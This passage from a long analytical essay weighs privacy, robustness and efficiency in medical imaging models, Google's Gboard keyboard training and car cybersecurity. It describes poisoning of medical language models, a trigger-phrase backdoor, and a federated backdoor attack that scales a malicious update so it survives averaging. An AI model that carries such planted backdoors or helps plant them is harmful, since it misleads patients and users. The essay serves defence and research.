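For the first two, the score in the table is Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect answers. For the liver scans it is the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one. The worst-case and relaxed columns give calculated upper limits on the chance of reconstruction. The realistic column gives the share of images that the server's attack recovered in tests.

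| Dataset | Privacy budget (ε) | Score | Worst-case | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | no privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
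| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | no privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | liver 42.8%, tumour 1.0% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | liver 74.7%, tumour 3.0% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | 20 | liver 79.1%, tumour 5.6% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | liver 91.2%, tumour 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | no privacy | liver 91.6%, tumour 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A hospital with over a million images can train a model with strict privacy and lose little performance. At ε = 8, the RadImageNet model loses three points, and even the worst-case attacker has almost no chance of reconstructing an image. The liver tumour model, trained on 131 scans, isn't good even without privacy and is useless at any ε up to 20. A hospital worried about the worst case should not release it, while one worried only about the dishonest server can use ε = 10⁹ and lose almost no performance.

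Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. Even their realistic attack assumes a lot, because a hospital that inspected the model would notice the extra layer. A server that can't control the number of images per step does much worse. At the real batch size of 3,328, it could reconstruct fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images even when the hospital added no noise.

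### Why a large budget can still protect

This result is partly due to the limit ε sets on how certain an attacker, such as the former husband, can become. A model can raise his odds of being right by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2,981 at ε = 8. If he starts with even odds that a patient is in the data, that is enough to make him almost sure. But if he wants to guess 20 independent yes-or-no facts about her, each as likely as not, there are about a million combinations, and the model can raise his chance of getting them all right from one in a million to at most about one in 350. A larger ε can therefore still protect patients when the attacker has more to guess.

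*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) proves, for a closely related measure of the privacy budget, that nobody can accurately reconstruct a record while the budget is far smaller than the amount of information the record contains. For linear regression, a simple kind of model, reconstruction becomes feasible once the budget roughly equals the number of values involved.

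In the preprint of *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), Ziller and colleagues give the size of an image as several million bits, so a privacy budget of 10⁹ is hundreds of times too large for this theory to guarantee protection. At that budget, the only evidence of protection is that known attacks fail.

A hospital can also choose ε by working backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, suggest limiting how confident an attacker could become and converting that limit into ε. In the simplest version, suppose the hospital decides that an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion should never get beyond 25%. The odds would rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a factor of three, so ε should be at most ln 3, or about 1.1. If the attacker starts at 0.1% and may reach 10%,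 the limit on ε is about 4.7. Hospital managers can probably discuss these percentages more usefully than ε itself.

### When membership is the secret

Ziller and colleagues considered membership inference "of very low practical relevance" because the attacker needs the patient's scan. This seems right for a model trained on everyone who had a chest X-ray at a large hospital, since membership reveals only that someone once had an X-ray there. But if a clinic trains a model only on people with HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis. A former spouse, employer or insurer might have an old scan of the patient without knowing about the infection.

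Two of the study's senior researchers, Daniel Rückert and Georgios Kaissis, have since helped to show that average results understated the risk. Earlier studies had averaged the success of membership inference attacks over all patients and found them little better than chance, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, measured membership inference separately for each patient. The Munich research centre MCML (2026) reports that the attacks failed for a large part of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost complete certainty. Rückert called this "not a tolerable risk".

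Patients with unusual records are the most exposed. A summary from Nature Asia lists people with rare diseases and people from minority racial groups among them. The attack's average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for the hospital's choice. An attack that is correct for 51% of patients overall may still be correct almost every time for the few whom exposure would harm most.

Larger models also leak more, sometimes without being better at diagnosis. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained 200 small models on top of each of several existing image models, each on a random half of the patients in their audit group, to compare how a model handled a patient's X-rays when it had and had not trained on them. On CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, they tried two designs on top of RAD-DINO, an image model built for radiology. An attack had a 69%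 chance of ranking a training record above one not used in training with the simpler design, and a 91% chance with the more complex design. The simpler design was slightly better at diagnosis (77.2% against 76.6% on a similar scale). RAD-DINO's developers had trained it partly on CheXpert, so the leak may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a hospital should try a simpler model before it accepts lower accuracy in exchange for privacy.

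A privacy budget calculated per image can understate the privacy loss for patients with several scans. Ziller and colleagues calculated ε per image because RadImageNet does not record which images belong to the same person. The 15,000 CheXpert patients in Askari and Golnari's sample had about three images each. Three images at ε = 8 each can add up to a budget of 24 for the patient, so the hospital should ask developers for a budget per patient.

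### Better attacks and faulty software

Choosing a huge privacy budget because today's attacks fail is risky, since attackers improve. When Smith and colleagues adjusted an attack on face-recognition defences that had looked private, the defences leaked several times as much. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn against arbitrarily high budgets, although they prefer a very high budget to none.

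Audits suggest that the proven privacy budget, ε, exaggerates the real leak less than some had hoped. The proven ε is an upper limit on the leak, and audits using planted records, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend, give a lower limit. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits of DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, came within about 30% of the proven value under several threat models, including one in which the attacker sees only the finished model. A proven budget of 8 could therefore correspond to a real one of around 6. These audits use deliberately strange records, which most patients' scans don't resemble, but the scans of a patient with a rare disease might be nearly as unusual.

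Modi and colleagues then added a filter that removes suspicious records during training. The proven budget stayed the same, but audits found almost no leak. Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered method is much more private than anyone has proved or the audits miss the remaining leak. They also caution that the audited value measures resistance only to current attacks. A hospital can use an audit to catch a bad model, but a model that passes may still leak.

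Audits test membership inference, so they don't contradict the finding that differential privacy stops reconstruction even at large budgets. They do suggest that ε measures membership risk fairly accurately, and that a clinic that needs to hide who is in its training data shouldn't dismiss it as too pessimistic.

Software can also weaken the guarantee. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that many proofs cover the noisy sum of the gradients, but the programs divide that sum by the actual or expected number of records in the batch, which can reveal extra information. Under the stated guarantee, an attacker willing to miss half of the people in the training data would wrongly flag more than 40% of outsiders. With the division, he could get this below 20% in some settings. Wang and colleagues audited four private training methods, three of which used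 Opacus, a widely used library from Meta, and all four leaked more than the stated guarantee allows. The tests used small datasets and single training steps, so the effect on a finished hospital model is uncertain.

### Buying accuracy back

A moderate privacy budget seems to suit most hospitals with enough data. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models usually remained clinically useful at ε of about 10, especially for images, while ε of about 1 often reduced accuracy a lot. In one of the studies, a chest X-ray model scored 89.7% without differential privacy, 87.4% at ε = 7.9 and 84.0% at ε = 0.5. Accuracy on skin images fell far more, from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and about 43% at ε = 3. Moderate budgets also stop some practical attacks. In *CANAL* (2026), membership inference on the noisy image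 features was no better than guessing at ε = 2 and ε = 8, and attempts to rebuild the images failed.

The data a model is pretrained on can matter more than its privacy budget (ε). In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained X-ray models on 591,884 images from five datasets. They measured how often a model ranks a patient with a finding above one without it, so guessing would score 50%. At ε ≤ 1, models pretrained on ordinary photographs averaged 66.8%, and models pretrained on other chest X-rays averaged 82.1%. Relaxing the budget to 9 raised the average for the models pretrained on X-rays only to about 83%.

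But the privacy budget covers only the hospital's own patients, so the 153,255 X-rays used for pretraining had no protection. Ziller and colleagues had refused to pretrain on non-public medical data for this reason. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues made the pretraining private as well, the average at ε ≤ 1 fell to 77.2%, which was still better than pretraining on photographs.

### Whether small groups pay more

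Ziller and colleagues found that performance dropped most on the smaller datasets, which fits the expectation that noise hurts small groups most. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also found the largest drop, from 88.5% to 59.4% at ε ≤ 1, on the dataset with only 12,000 training images when the model was first trained on photographs.

The evidence on groups of patients within a dataset is more limited and less consistent. Mohammadi and colleagues found only five studies that examined it. Private training on recordings of disordered speech hurt some age groups more than others. But a large evaluation on medical images found that the loss depended on how hard the diagnosis was and did not correlate with group size. At ε between 5 and 10, the gaps between groups stayed stable, and some underrepresented groups even did better. Most studies looked at one privacy budget and one characteristic at a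 time, so they provide little evidence on, for example, older women with a rare condition.

Small groups also benefit most from privacy protection. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups were the most exposed to membership inference in every dataset it tested. A hospital that raises ε to improve diagnoses for these patients also makes them easier to identify in the training data. It should compare accuracy and leakage for each group before choosing a privacy budget. For a rare disease, collecting more cases or not releasing the model may be better.

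### Altered scans

Hospitals tend to rank adversarial robustness low, although an attack could do serious harm. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used a neural network to add lung cancers to CT scans and remove real ones. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with tumours removed. After a warning, they were still fooled by 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. With a hospital's permission, the researchers also planted a small device there and intercepted scans on their way from the scanner.

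The usual reply is that an attacker who can reach the scans has easier ways to do harm, such as changing the radiologist's written report or a prescription, which takes no neural network. Raff and colleagues make the same argument about banks. But a forged scan can also mislead a second doctor who distrusts the report and checks the image. Adversarial training against small changes would not help much, because these scans show a convincing tumour that fooled people too. Encrypting scans and having the scanner sign them digitally would address the attack directly, and both are general security measures.

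Fraud is a more believable motive than murder for attacking a hospital model. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, worried that doctors could adjust images so that an insurer's software would approve a payment. Doctors control the images they submit, so they wouldn't need to break into a system. But Finlayson and colleagues noted that some doctors already get higher payments by billing under a more expensive code, which is simpler.

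The easier-route argument is weaker for devices that treat patients at home. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 authorised devices and judged 11 vulnerable to false data sent through connected equipment, such as glucose meters, phones and cameras. One of them predicts insulin doses, so a false reading could kill someone. They based their judgement on known flaws in the connected equipment and published attacks on similar models, not on successful attacks on the devices themselves.

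For an insulin device, the integrity of readings should come before privacy, even though the device, like the hospital's X-ray model, holds health data. Protection again comes mostly from general security, including authenticated connections to the meter, plus a hard limit on the dose. Such checks would also catch accidents. Mitra and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80% of reported problems with these devices involved missing or faulty data.

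### Poisoned medical models

Mohammadi and colleagues found that most studies of attacks on private medical models tested membership inference, a privacy attack, and overlooked poisoning. The omission is harder to excuse for language models, because their developers collect training text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) with false claims about vaccines. This was 0.001% of the data, or about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than a clean one, a modest increase. But it did as well on the usual medical tests, so a hospital comparing test scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

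The number of poisoned articles is probably a better guide than the percentage, since Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents regardless of model size. However, their backdoor only had to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Alber and colleagues wanted the model to make false medical claims in answers to ordinary questions, which may take more poisoned text.

A hospital that buys a language model can't inspect its training data, but it can check the answers. Alber and colleagues compared the claims in a model's output with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. This kind of check can also catch errors that nobody planted. A hospital that trains an X-ray model on its own scans faces a much smaller risk of poisoning, because an outsider would first have to get into its records.

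### Two breaches in 2024

Attackers broke into Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor owned by UnitedHealth Group, on 12 February 2024. Andrew Witty, then the group's chief executive, told Congress that they had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication. Nine days later, the attackers locked the company's systems with ransomware. The group paid a $22 million ransom and put the total cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. It later estimated that the breach had affected about 190 million people, whose stolen data could include diagnoses, test results and insurance details.

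The harm went beyond privacy. In an American Hospital Association survey of almost 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment, and 94% reported financial damage. In May 2024, ransomware also hit the hospital chain Ascension after an employee downloaded a malicious file. Some of its hospitals diverted ambulances, staff worked on paper for weeks, and the breach affected about 5.6 million people.

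Differential privacy would have protected none of these people, as with the theft of the invented bank's database. By comparison, a successful membership inference attack on an X-ray model confirms one fact about one person whose scan the attacker already has. A hospital with money for only one project should therefore secure its remote logins and test its backups before it tunes the privacy budget, ε. If it then shares a model externally, tuning ε becomes worthwhile, especially when the training data come from patients with a single stigmatised disease.

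## Phone keyboards

Unlike a hospital, which already holds the scans it trains on, a keyboard maker usually doesn't hold what people type. If it collected that text, it would be taking on some of the most sensitive data there is, including medical questions and messages to lovers. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has more than five billion downloads. It suggests a likely next word above the keys, and its models improve by learning from real typing. Google puts privacy first, including some privacy from Google itself. Efficiency comes second, because training has to fit around the normal use of millions of phones, and resistance to sabotage comes last.

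Federated learning makes this order possible. Phones train a shared model on data that stays on the device and send only model updates. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Google first showed in 2017 that the method could work.

### What an update gives away

Anyone who can read an update can often work out what the phone's owner typed, even though the update is just a long list of numbers. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed how to do this using the next-word model they extracted from the Gboard app. Their attacker is a server that follows the training procedure but reads whatever it receives.

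The model's last layer has one adjustable number for each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary. Training on a sentence makes the words in it more likely and all other words less likely, so the numbers for the typed words move in the opposite direction from the rest. The attacker subtracts the old model from the updated one to see which words were typed. When Suliman and Leith trained the model on the six-word sentence "learning online is not so private", exactly six numbers stood out.

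To put the recovered words in order, the attacker gives the updated model one of them and has it predict the next, allowing only other recovered words. The attacker keeps the sentences that the update made much more likely under the model. In tests on between 16 and 256 short text messages, the attack recovered most of the words under almost every training setting, and longer training on the phone made the sentences easier to rebuild. Adding noise on the phone protected the messages only when the noise was strong enough to ruin the model.

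Suliman and Leith showed that keeping the text on the phone isn't enough to keep it private if the operator can read each phone's update. They ran their experiments on their own computers, so they did not show that Google reads anyone's messages.

### One training round

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how Google trained more than twenty Gboard models. In each training round, the server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection. Each phone trains the model on its owner's recent typing, then subtracts the model it received from the trained one. The result is the phone's update, a list of between 2.4 million and 6.4 million numbers.

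The phone then clips the update, which means shrinking it if its overall length is above a limit C:

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of update)

Clipping limits how much any one person can change the model. Google settled on a maximum update length of C = 5 for British English, so an update of length 20 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 3 stays as it is.

The next technique is secure aggregation, a form of cryptography that lets a server see the sum of many updates but not any individual update. In a simplified version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three phones want to send 3, 5 and 1, and all sums wrap around at 100. The first and second phones share the secret 40, the first and third share 71, and the second and third share 15.

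- The first phone sends 3 + 40 + 71 = 114, which wraps to 14.
- The second sends 5 − 40 + 15 = −20, which wraps to 80.
- The third sends 1 − 71 − 15 = −85, which wraps to 15.

The three messages look random, but they add up to 109, which wraps to 9, the sum of 3, 5 and 1. The real protocol must also handle phones that lose their connection halfway. Because the protocol works only on whole numbers, each phone first scales its update up and rounds it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a keyboard example in which the server learns that at least one person in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

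Finally, the server adds random noise, divides by the number of phones and updates the model. The noise has a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier. With z = 7 and C = 5, this is 35, seven times the most that one phone can contribute. Google's algorithm adds the noise to the running total of all rounds so far, so its protection doesn't depend on picking participants at random. Other private training methods get much of their protection from random selection, but Google can't use it because phones join only while they are plugged in.

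These steps gave users only limited privacy from Google. The server added the noise after summing the updates, so it briefly held the exact sum, and users had to trust it to add the noise at all. Secure aggregation also made training notably slower, and Xu and colleagues used it for only two models, US English and Spanish. For the others, Google's server could have read individual updates. Two years later, *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) still described a system "with a trusted server". Suliman and Leith point out that even with secure aggregation, users have to trust whoever checks that the other phones are real. A dishonest operator could fill a round with phones of its own and subtract their updates from the sum to recover a real user's update.

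Distributed differential privacy falls between central and local differential privacy. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes using it to train Android's text-selection feature. Each phone adds a little noise before secure aggregation, so the server never holds an exact sum. For the total noise to have a standard deviation of 35, each of 6,500 phones would need to add noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.43, because the total grows with the square root of the number of phones when the noise is independent.

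### Phones as the price of privacy

Google strengthened privacy mainly by using more computation on people's phones. Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones per round and a multiplier of 7. The ratio of phones to noise was almost the same in both settings, and so was the models' accuracy, but the second setting gave far stronger privacy and used 13 times as many phones per round. In live tests, the private models for US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English did about as well as the models without differential privacy that they replaced.

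A company with few users can't make this trade. Privacy weakens each time a phone takes part, so Google made phones wait up to six days before joining again. In a small population, the same phones have to come back sooner. The Brazilian Portuguese model had about 16.6 million eligible devices, and a phone could take part at most three times in 3,600 rounds. The European Portuguese model had about 830,000, and a phone could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds. By Google's measure, the European model's privacy loss was about four times as high as the Brazilian model's.

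That measure is zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, whose parameter ρ (rho) can be summed over many rounds. A smaller ρ means a stronger guarantee, as with ε. Xu and colleagues converted ρ to ε for seven models that rank words as people type, and got ε values from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for European Portuguese, with a δ of one in ten billion. Google first put a formal guarantee into production in February 2022, for Spanish, with ρ = 0.81, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). By July 2025, every Gboard production model trained on user data had a formal guarantee, according to Xu and Zhang.

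The latest figure comes from *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), whose best English model has ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in production. The paper gives no ε, but the conversion that reproduces Xu and colleagues' figures gives about 4.1 for the new model and about 7.5 for the old one, at the same δ. Google describes the privacy budget as three times smaller, which is true of ρ, but ε falls by less than half. In the worst case, an ε of 4.1 would still let an attacker who starts at even odds become about 98% sure that a certain phone took part. As with hospital scans, this guarantee protects much better against someone trying to guess whole sentences.

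The guarantee also has limits that ε doesn't show:

- It covers a device. Someone who types on a phone and a tablet gets less protection.
- It covers one model at a time. In 2023 the German next-word model had ρ = 0.48 and the German ranking model 0.89, so a phone that contributed to both had a combined loss of up to 1.37.
- In the 2023 system it held only for phones that followed the rules, and it left out the small cost of tuning the training settings.
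- It protects against people who have the finished model. It says nothing about an operator who reads updates as they arrive.

Differential privacy can also let a keyboard maker use data it would otherwise have to leave alone. Microsoft's SwiftKey had limited itself to typing data from 2018 or earlier because of privacy rules such as the GDPR. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that private training let SwiftKey use newer text.

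### Sealed hardware

In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them instead of computing updates. This reverses the original idea of federated learning, that the data never leaves the phone.

Trusted execution environments now provide the protection. These are sealed areas of a server's processor, designed so that even the server's owner can't read the data inside or change the program while it runs. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to use its data. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs, which train the model, add the noise and release only the result. Outsiders can read the programs in the log, so for the first time they can check that Google adds the noise it promises.

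The new system is more efficient as well. The old one depended on which phones happened to be available. While training a Japanese model for 38 days, it used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Since it has the data in hand, it can also space out each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, Daly and colleagues compare:

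| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Training the model with ρ = 0.215 took three weeks, compared with two months for the earlier production model. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast and corrected about as many words with either model.

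Users now have to trust processors from AMD and Intel to keep data confidential, instead of trusting Google to add the noise. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses. The operator can also see which uploads each round uses, though not their contents. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that such hardware doesn't resolve the privacy concerns around private messages.

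### Sabotage by phone

A server that sees only the sum of thousands of updates can't pick out a malicious one. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan use Gboard as a main example of this drawback in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2025). They write that two compromised phones could plant a backdoor in a keyboard model protected by secure aggregation and differential privacy, and make it suggest the attacker's words with 94% success. They cite *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), but its results are rather different.

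Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated 83,293 participants on one server rather than using real phones. They gave each participant the posts of one Reddit user and picked 100 participants at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An advertiser could use the same attack to make the model suggest a brand.

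An ordinary poisoned update would disappear in the average. So the attacker trains a complete backdoored model X that is otherwise as good as the shared model G, and sends

G + 100 × (X − G)

The server averages 100 contributions, which divides the attacker's exaggerated change by 100 and leaves X − G. Late in training, the honest updates nearly cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly X. A single such update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%, and the rate then fell gradually as honest phones kept training. The model's ordinary accuracy did not drop.

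An attacker needed to control only 8 of about 80,000 participants to keep the backdoor working at an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Allouah and colleagues probably had this result in mind, since they give the same share of attackers, 0.01%. The 94% in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper is instead the share of the model's parameters that represent individual words.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not run secure aggregation either, but they argued that it would make the attack easier, because nobody could detect the exaggerated update or trace it to a phone. This seems right, since secure aggregation produces the same sum as ordinary addition. The problem is worse in Google's procedure, where each phone clips its own update, because a hacked phone could skip the clipping and a server that sees only the sum couldn't tell.

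A separate experiment used clipping and noise with 1,000 participants per round, and the attacker kept within the clipping limit. The attacker then needed at least 50 of the 1,000 participants for the attack to work well, and with a clipping limit of 15 it failed for five of the ten phrases. Settings strong enough to stop the attack completely made the model much worse at predicting words. At the same proportion, an attacker would need about 325 of the 6,500 phones in a Gboard round, and would have to control around 500,000 of every ten million eligible phones to expect that many. The real number could be higher or lower because Google's model, clipping limit and noise are different, but two phones would almost certainly achieve nothing if the clipping works. Here the privacy defence also protects against sabotage, as it did for the film-review model.

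Allouah and colleagues also write that Suliman and Leith reproduced the backdoor attack against Gboard at production scale, but Suliman and Leith recovered typed words and did not sabotage the model. Their paper is evidence for hiding updates from the server, so it explains why Google might accept the risk of sabotage.

The risk seems acceptable. A planted suggestion can push a brand or a political slogan, but the user can see it and ignore it, while a leaked message can't be taken back. An attacker with hundreds of thousands of infected phones could probably earn more by stealing passwords from them.

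The new system should make sabotage harder still, though Daly and colleagues don't discuss this. Phones now send text instead of finished updates, and the clipping happens in the sealed hardware, so an attacker can't skip it or multiply his change by 100. He can still upload invented sentences, but in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' simulation, attackers who could only change the training data needed far more participants than the 8 needed when they could send altered models. The paper gives the larger number as 400 in one place and 2.5% (about 2,000) in another.

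### Averages that resist liars

A server that can read the updates could replace the average with a statistic that is harder to distort. Suppose five phones send the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100. The average is 21.6, but the median, or middle value, is 2, and a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is about 2.3. Robust aggregation methods like these do this for each of the model's millions of numbers.

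Robust aggregation methods, such as taking the median of the phones' updates, work less well for keyboards because people differ in what they type. Most phones in a round will never have used a given rare word, so the median change for that word is zero and the model doesn't learn it. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, training with the median lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Another method, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. It made the attack easier, because the attacker could submit a backdoored model very close to the current one and have the server adopt it whole.

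Filtering out odd updates has a similar weakness. The attacker can train his model both to contain the backdoor and to pass the filter, and honest updates vary so much that his is hard to tell apart from them. Secure aggregation therefore reduces the robustness of Google's system less than it first appears to.

More careful methods exist, but their computing cost rises steeply. Allouah and colleagues describe these:

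| Method | Cost or result |
|---|---|
| SMEA, as accurate as theory allows | grows exponentially with the number of saboteurs and with the cube of the model's size; tested with 7 users and 69 parameters |
| CAF, a faster successor | grows in proportion to the number of saboteurs and with the cube of the model's size |
| Trimmed mean on encrypted updates | over two minutes per round for 9 users and 713,000 parameters, 110 times slower than a plain encrypted average |

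Even the faster successor requires too much computation for Gboard. For the smallest model, with 2.4 million parameters, and 65 malicious phones out of 6,500, the formula gives about 9 × 10²⁰ steps per round, and Google needs at least a thousand rounds.

### What no algorithm can avoid

Some of the cost is unavoidable, at least under the strictest assumptions. Allouah and colleagues quote a lower bound that Allouah and others proved in 2023. Suppose n users each hold a list of d numbers and want to estimate the average list. Up to a share η (eta) of them may lie in any way they like. Every user must also protect their own messages with a privacy budget ε, because they trust nobody else to do it. Then the average squared error of any method is at least of the order of

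η/ε² + d/(ε²n) + ηG²

Here G² measures how much honest users' lists differ. The bound leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the error grows but not its exact size.

The last term is the error that sabotage can cause even without privacy protection. Suppose 1% of users lie, each sending a value 10G away from the true average. They are so few that they add little to the overall spread, so they look like honest people with unusual habits. Together they move the average by 1% of 10G, or 0.1G, so the squared error is 0.01G², which is ηG².

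The middle term is the error that privacy adds even when no user is malicious. Each user adds noise to each of d numbers, and averaging over more users removes more of it. The first term reflects the conflict between privacy and robustness. When ε is small, honest users' messages carry more noise, which makes false messages harder to detect, so a given share of malicious users does more harm.

If the first term dominates and the permitted error is fixed, η/ε² must stay constant. Halving ε therefore cuts the tolerable share of saboteurs, η, to a quarter. A system that tolerates 4% at ε = 8 tolerates 1% at ε = 4 and 0.25% at ε = 2.

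This doesn't describe a keyboard well. The first term is larger than the second only when ηn > d, meaning there are more hostile phones than model parameters. In a Gboard round, n is 6,500 and d is at least 2.4 million, so even if half the phones were hostile, the second term would be about 700 times the first. Under these assumptions, the noise alone would make the keyboard useless long before hostile phones mattered.

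The bound applies when users trust no server, so each phone must add enough noise to hide its user's data. Google avoids the bound by not making that assumption. If a trusted server, sealed hardware or secure aggregation stands between the phones and the operator, noise added once to the sum can protect every user. Adding noise with variance σ² on each of n phones leaves a variance of σ²/n in the average, while adding it once to the sum leaves σ²/n², which is 6,500 times less with 6,500 phones.

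### Whether all three can be had

Allouah and colleagues go beyond the theorem to argue that, under conventional worst-case assumptions, no machine learning system can have privacy, robustness and efficiency at once, so designers should choose two and knowingly relax the third. They place hospitals that train models together, as well as keyboards, near privacy and efficiency, and vehicle fleets near robustness and efficiency.

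The theorem supports only part of this. It proves a conflict between privacy, robustness and accuracy, but doesn't cover computing time. The argument for efficiency as a third limit is that the most accurate known methods are slow, and that researchers who combine privacy with robustness have rarely gone beyond small image datasets. This is a fair description of current methods, but someone may find a faster one. The practical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The keyboard attack did not happen as they describe it, and another of their examples, poisoned data used to tune a language model, involved no privacy protection.

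They still place Gboard correctly, and their argument for weaker threat models is better than their argument for impossibility. Worst-case analysis often assumes that all hostile users cooperate and that no intermediary can be trusted at all, but a partly trusted one is often available. A service that only shuffles messages, so that the server can't tell who sent which, can bring accuracy close to what a fully trusted server allows. Gboard's move to sealed hardware is a stronger example than any in their paper, because it improved both privacy and efficiency by changing whom users have to trust.

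It is riskier to assume that attackers are weak. An operator who assumes that few phones are hostile may be underestimating the attacker, as the builders of many broken defences did. Outsiders can inspect Google's published programs and test the chips, but neither they nor Google can count the infected phones.

Allouah and colleagues want operators to publish privacy, robustness and efficiency figures together, along with the attackers they assumed. One of their invented examples lists ε = 10, an accuracy loss of at most 10% when 1% of participants are hostile, and 40 kilobytes per user per round. Google could publish most of this information for Gboard. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Daly and colleagues report what share of hostile phones their models can withstand, but Google could measure this by simulating hostile phones in a copy of the system with the real clipping limit, noise and number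 of phones per round.

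## Cars

Carmakers have to put their priorities in writing. Under UN Regulation No. 155, a manufacturer that wants approval for a new type of vehicle must run a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to the whole vehicle. Engineers assess these risks with the threat analysis and risk assessment method in ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Unlike NIST's FIPS 199, this method rates how feasible an attack is as well as how much harm it would do, and it scores safety and privacy on the same scale.

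### From assets to a risk value

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes a method in which a team first lists the assets worth protecting, such as the key that authenticates software updates or a driver's location history. The team then describes how road users could be harmed and which threats could cause that harm.

The team rates each harm's effect on safety, finances, operation (whether the car still does its job) and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating has to follow ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023).

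Next, the team works out the steps an attacker would take and rates their feasibility. The standard allows any rating method and offers three examples. The most detailed adds up points for what the attack requires:

| Requirement | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Skill | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
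| Opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

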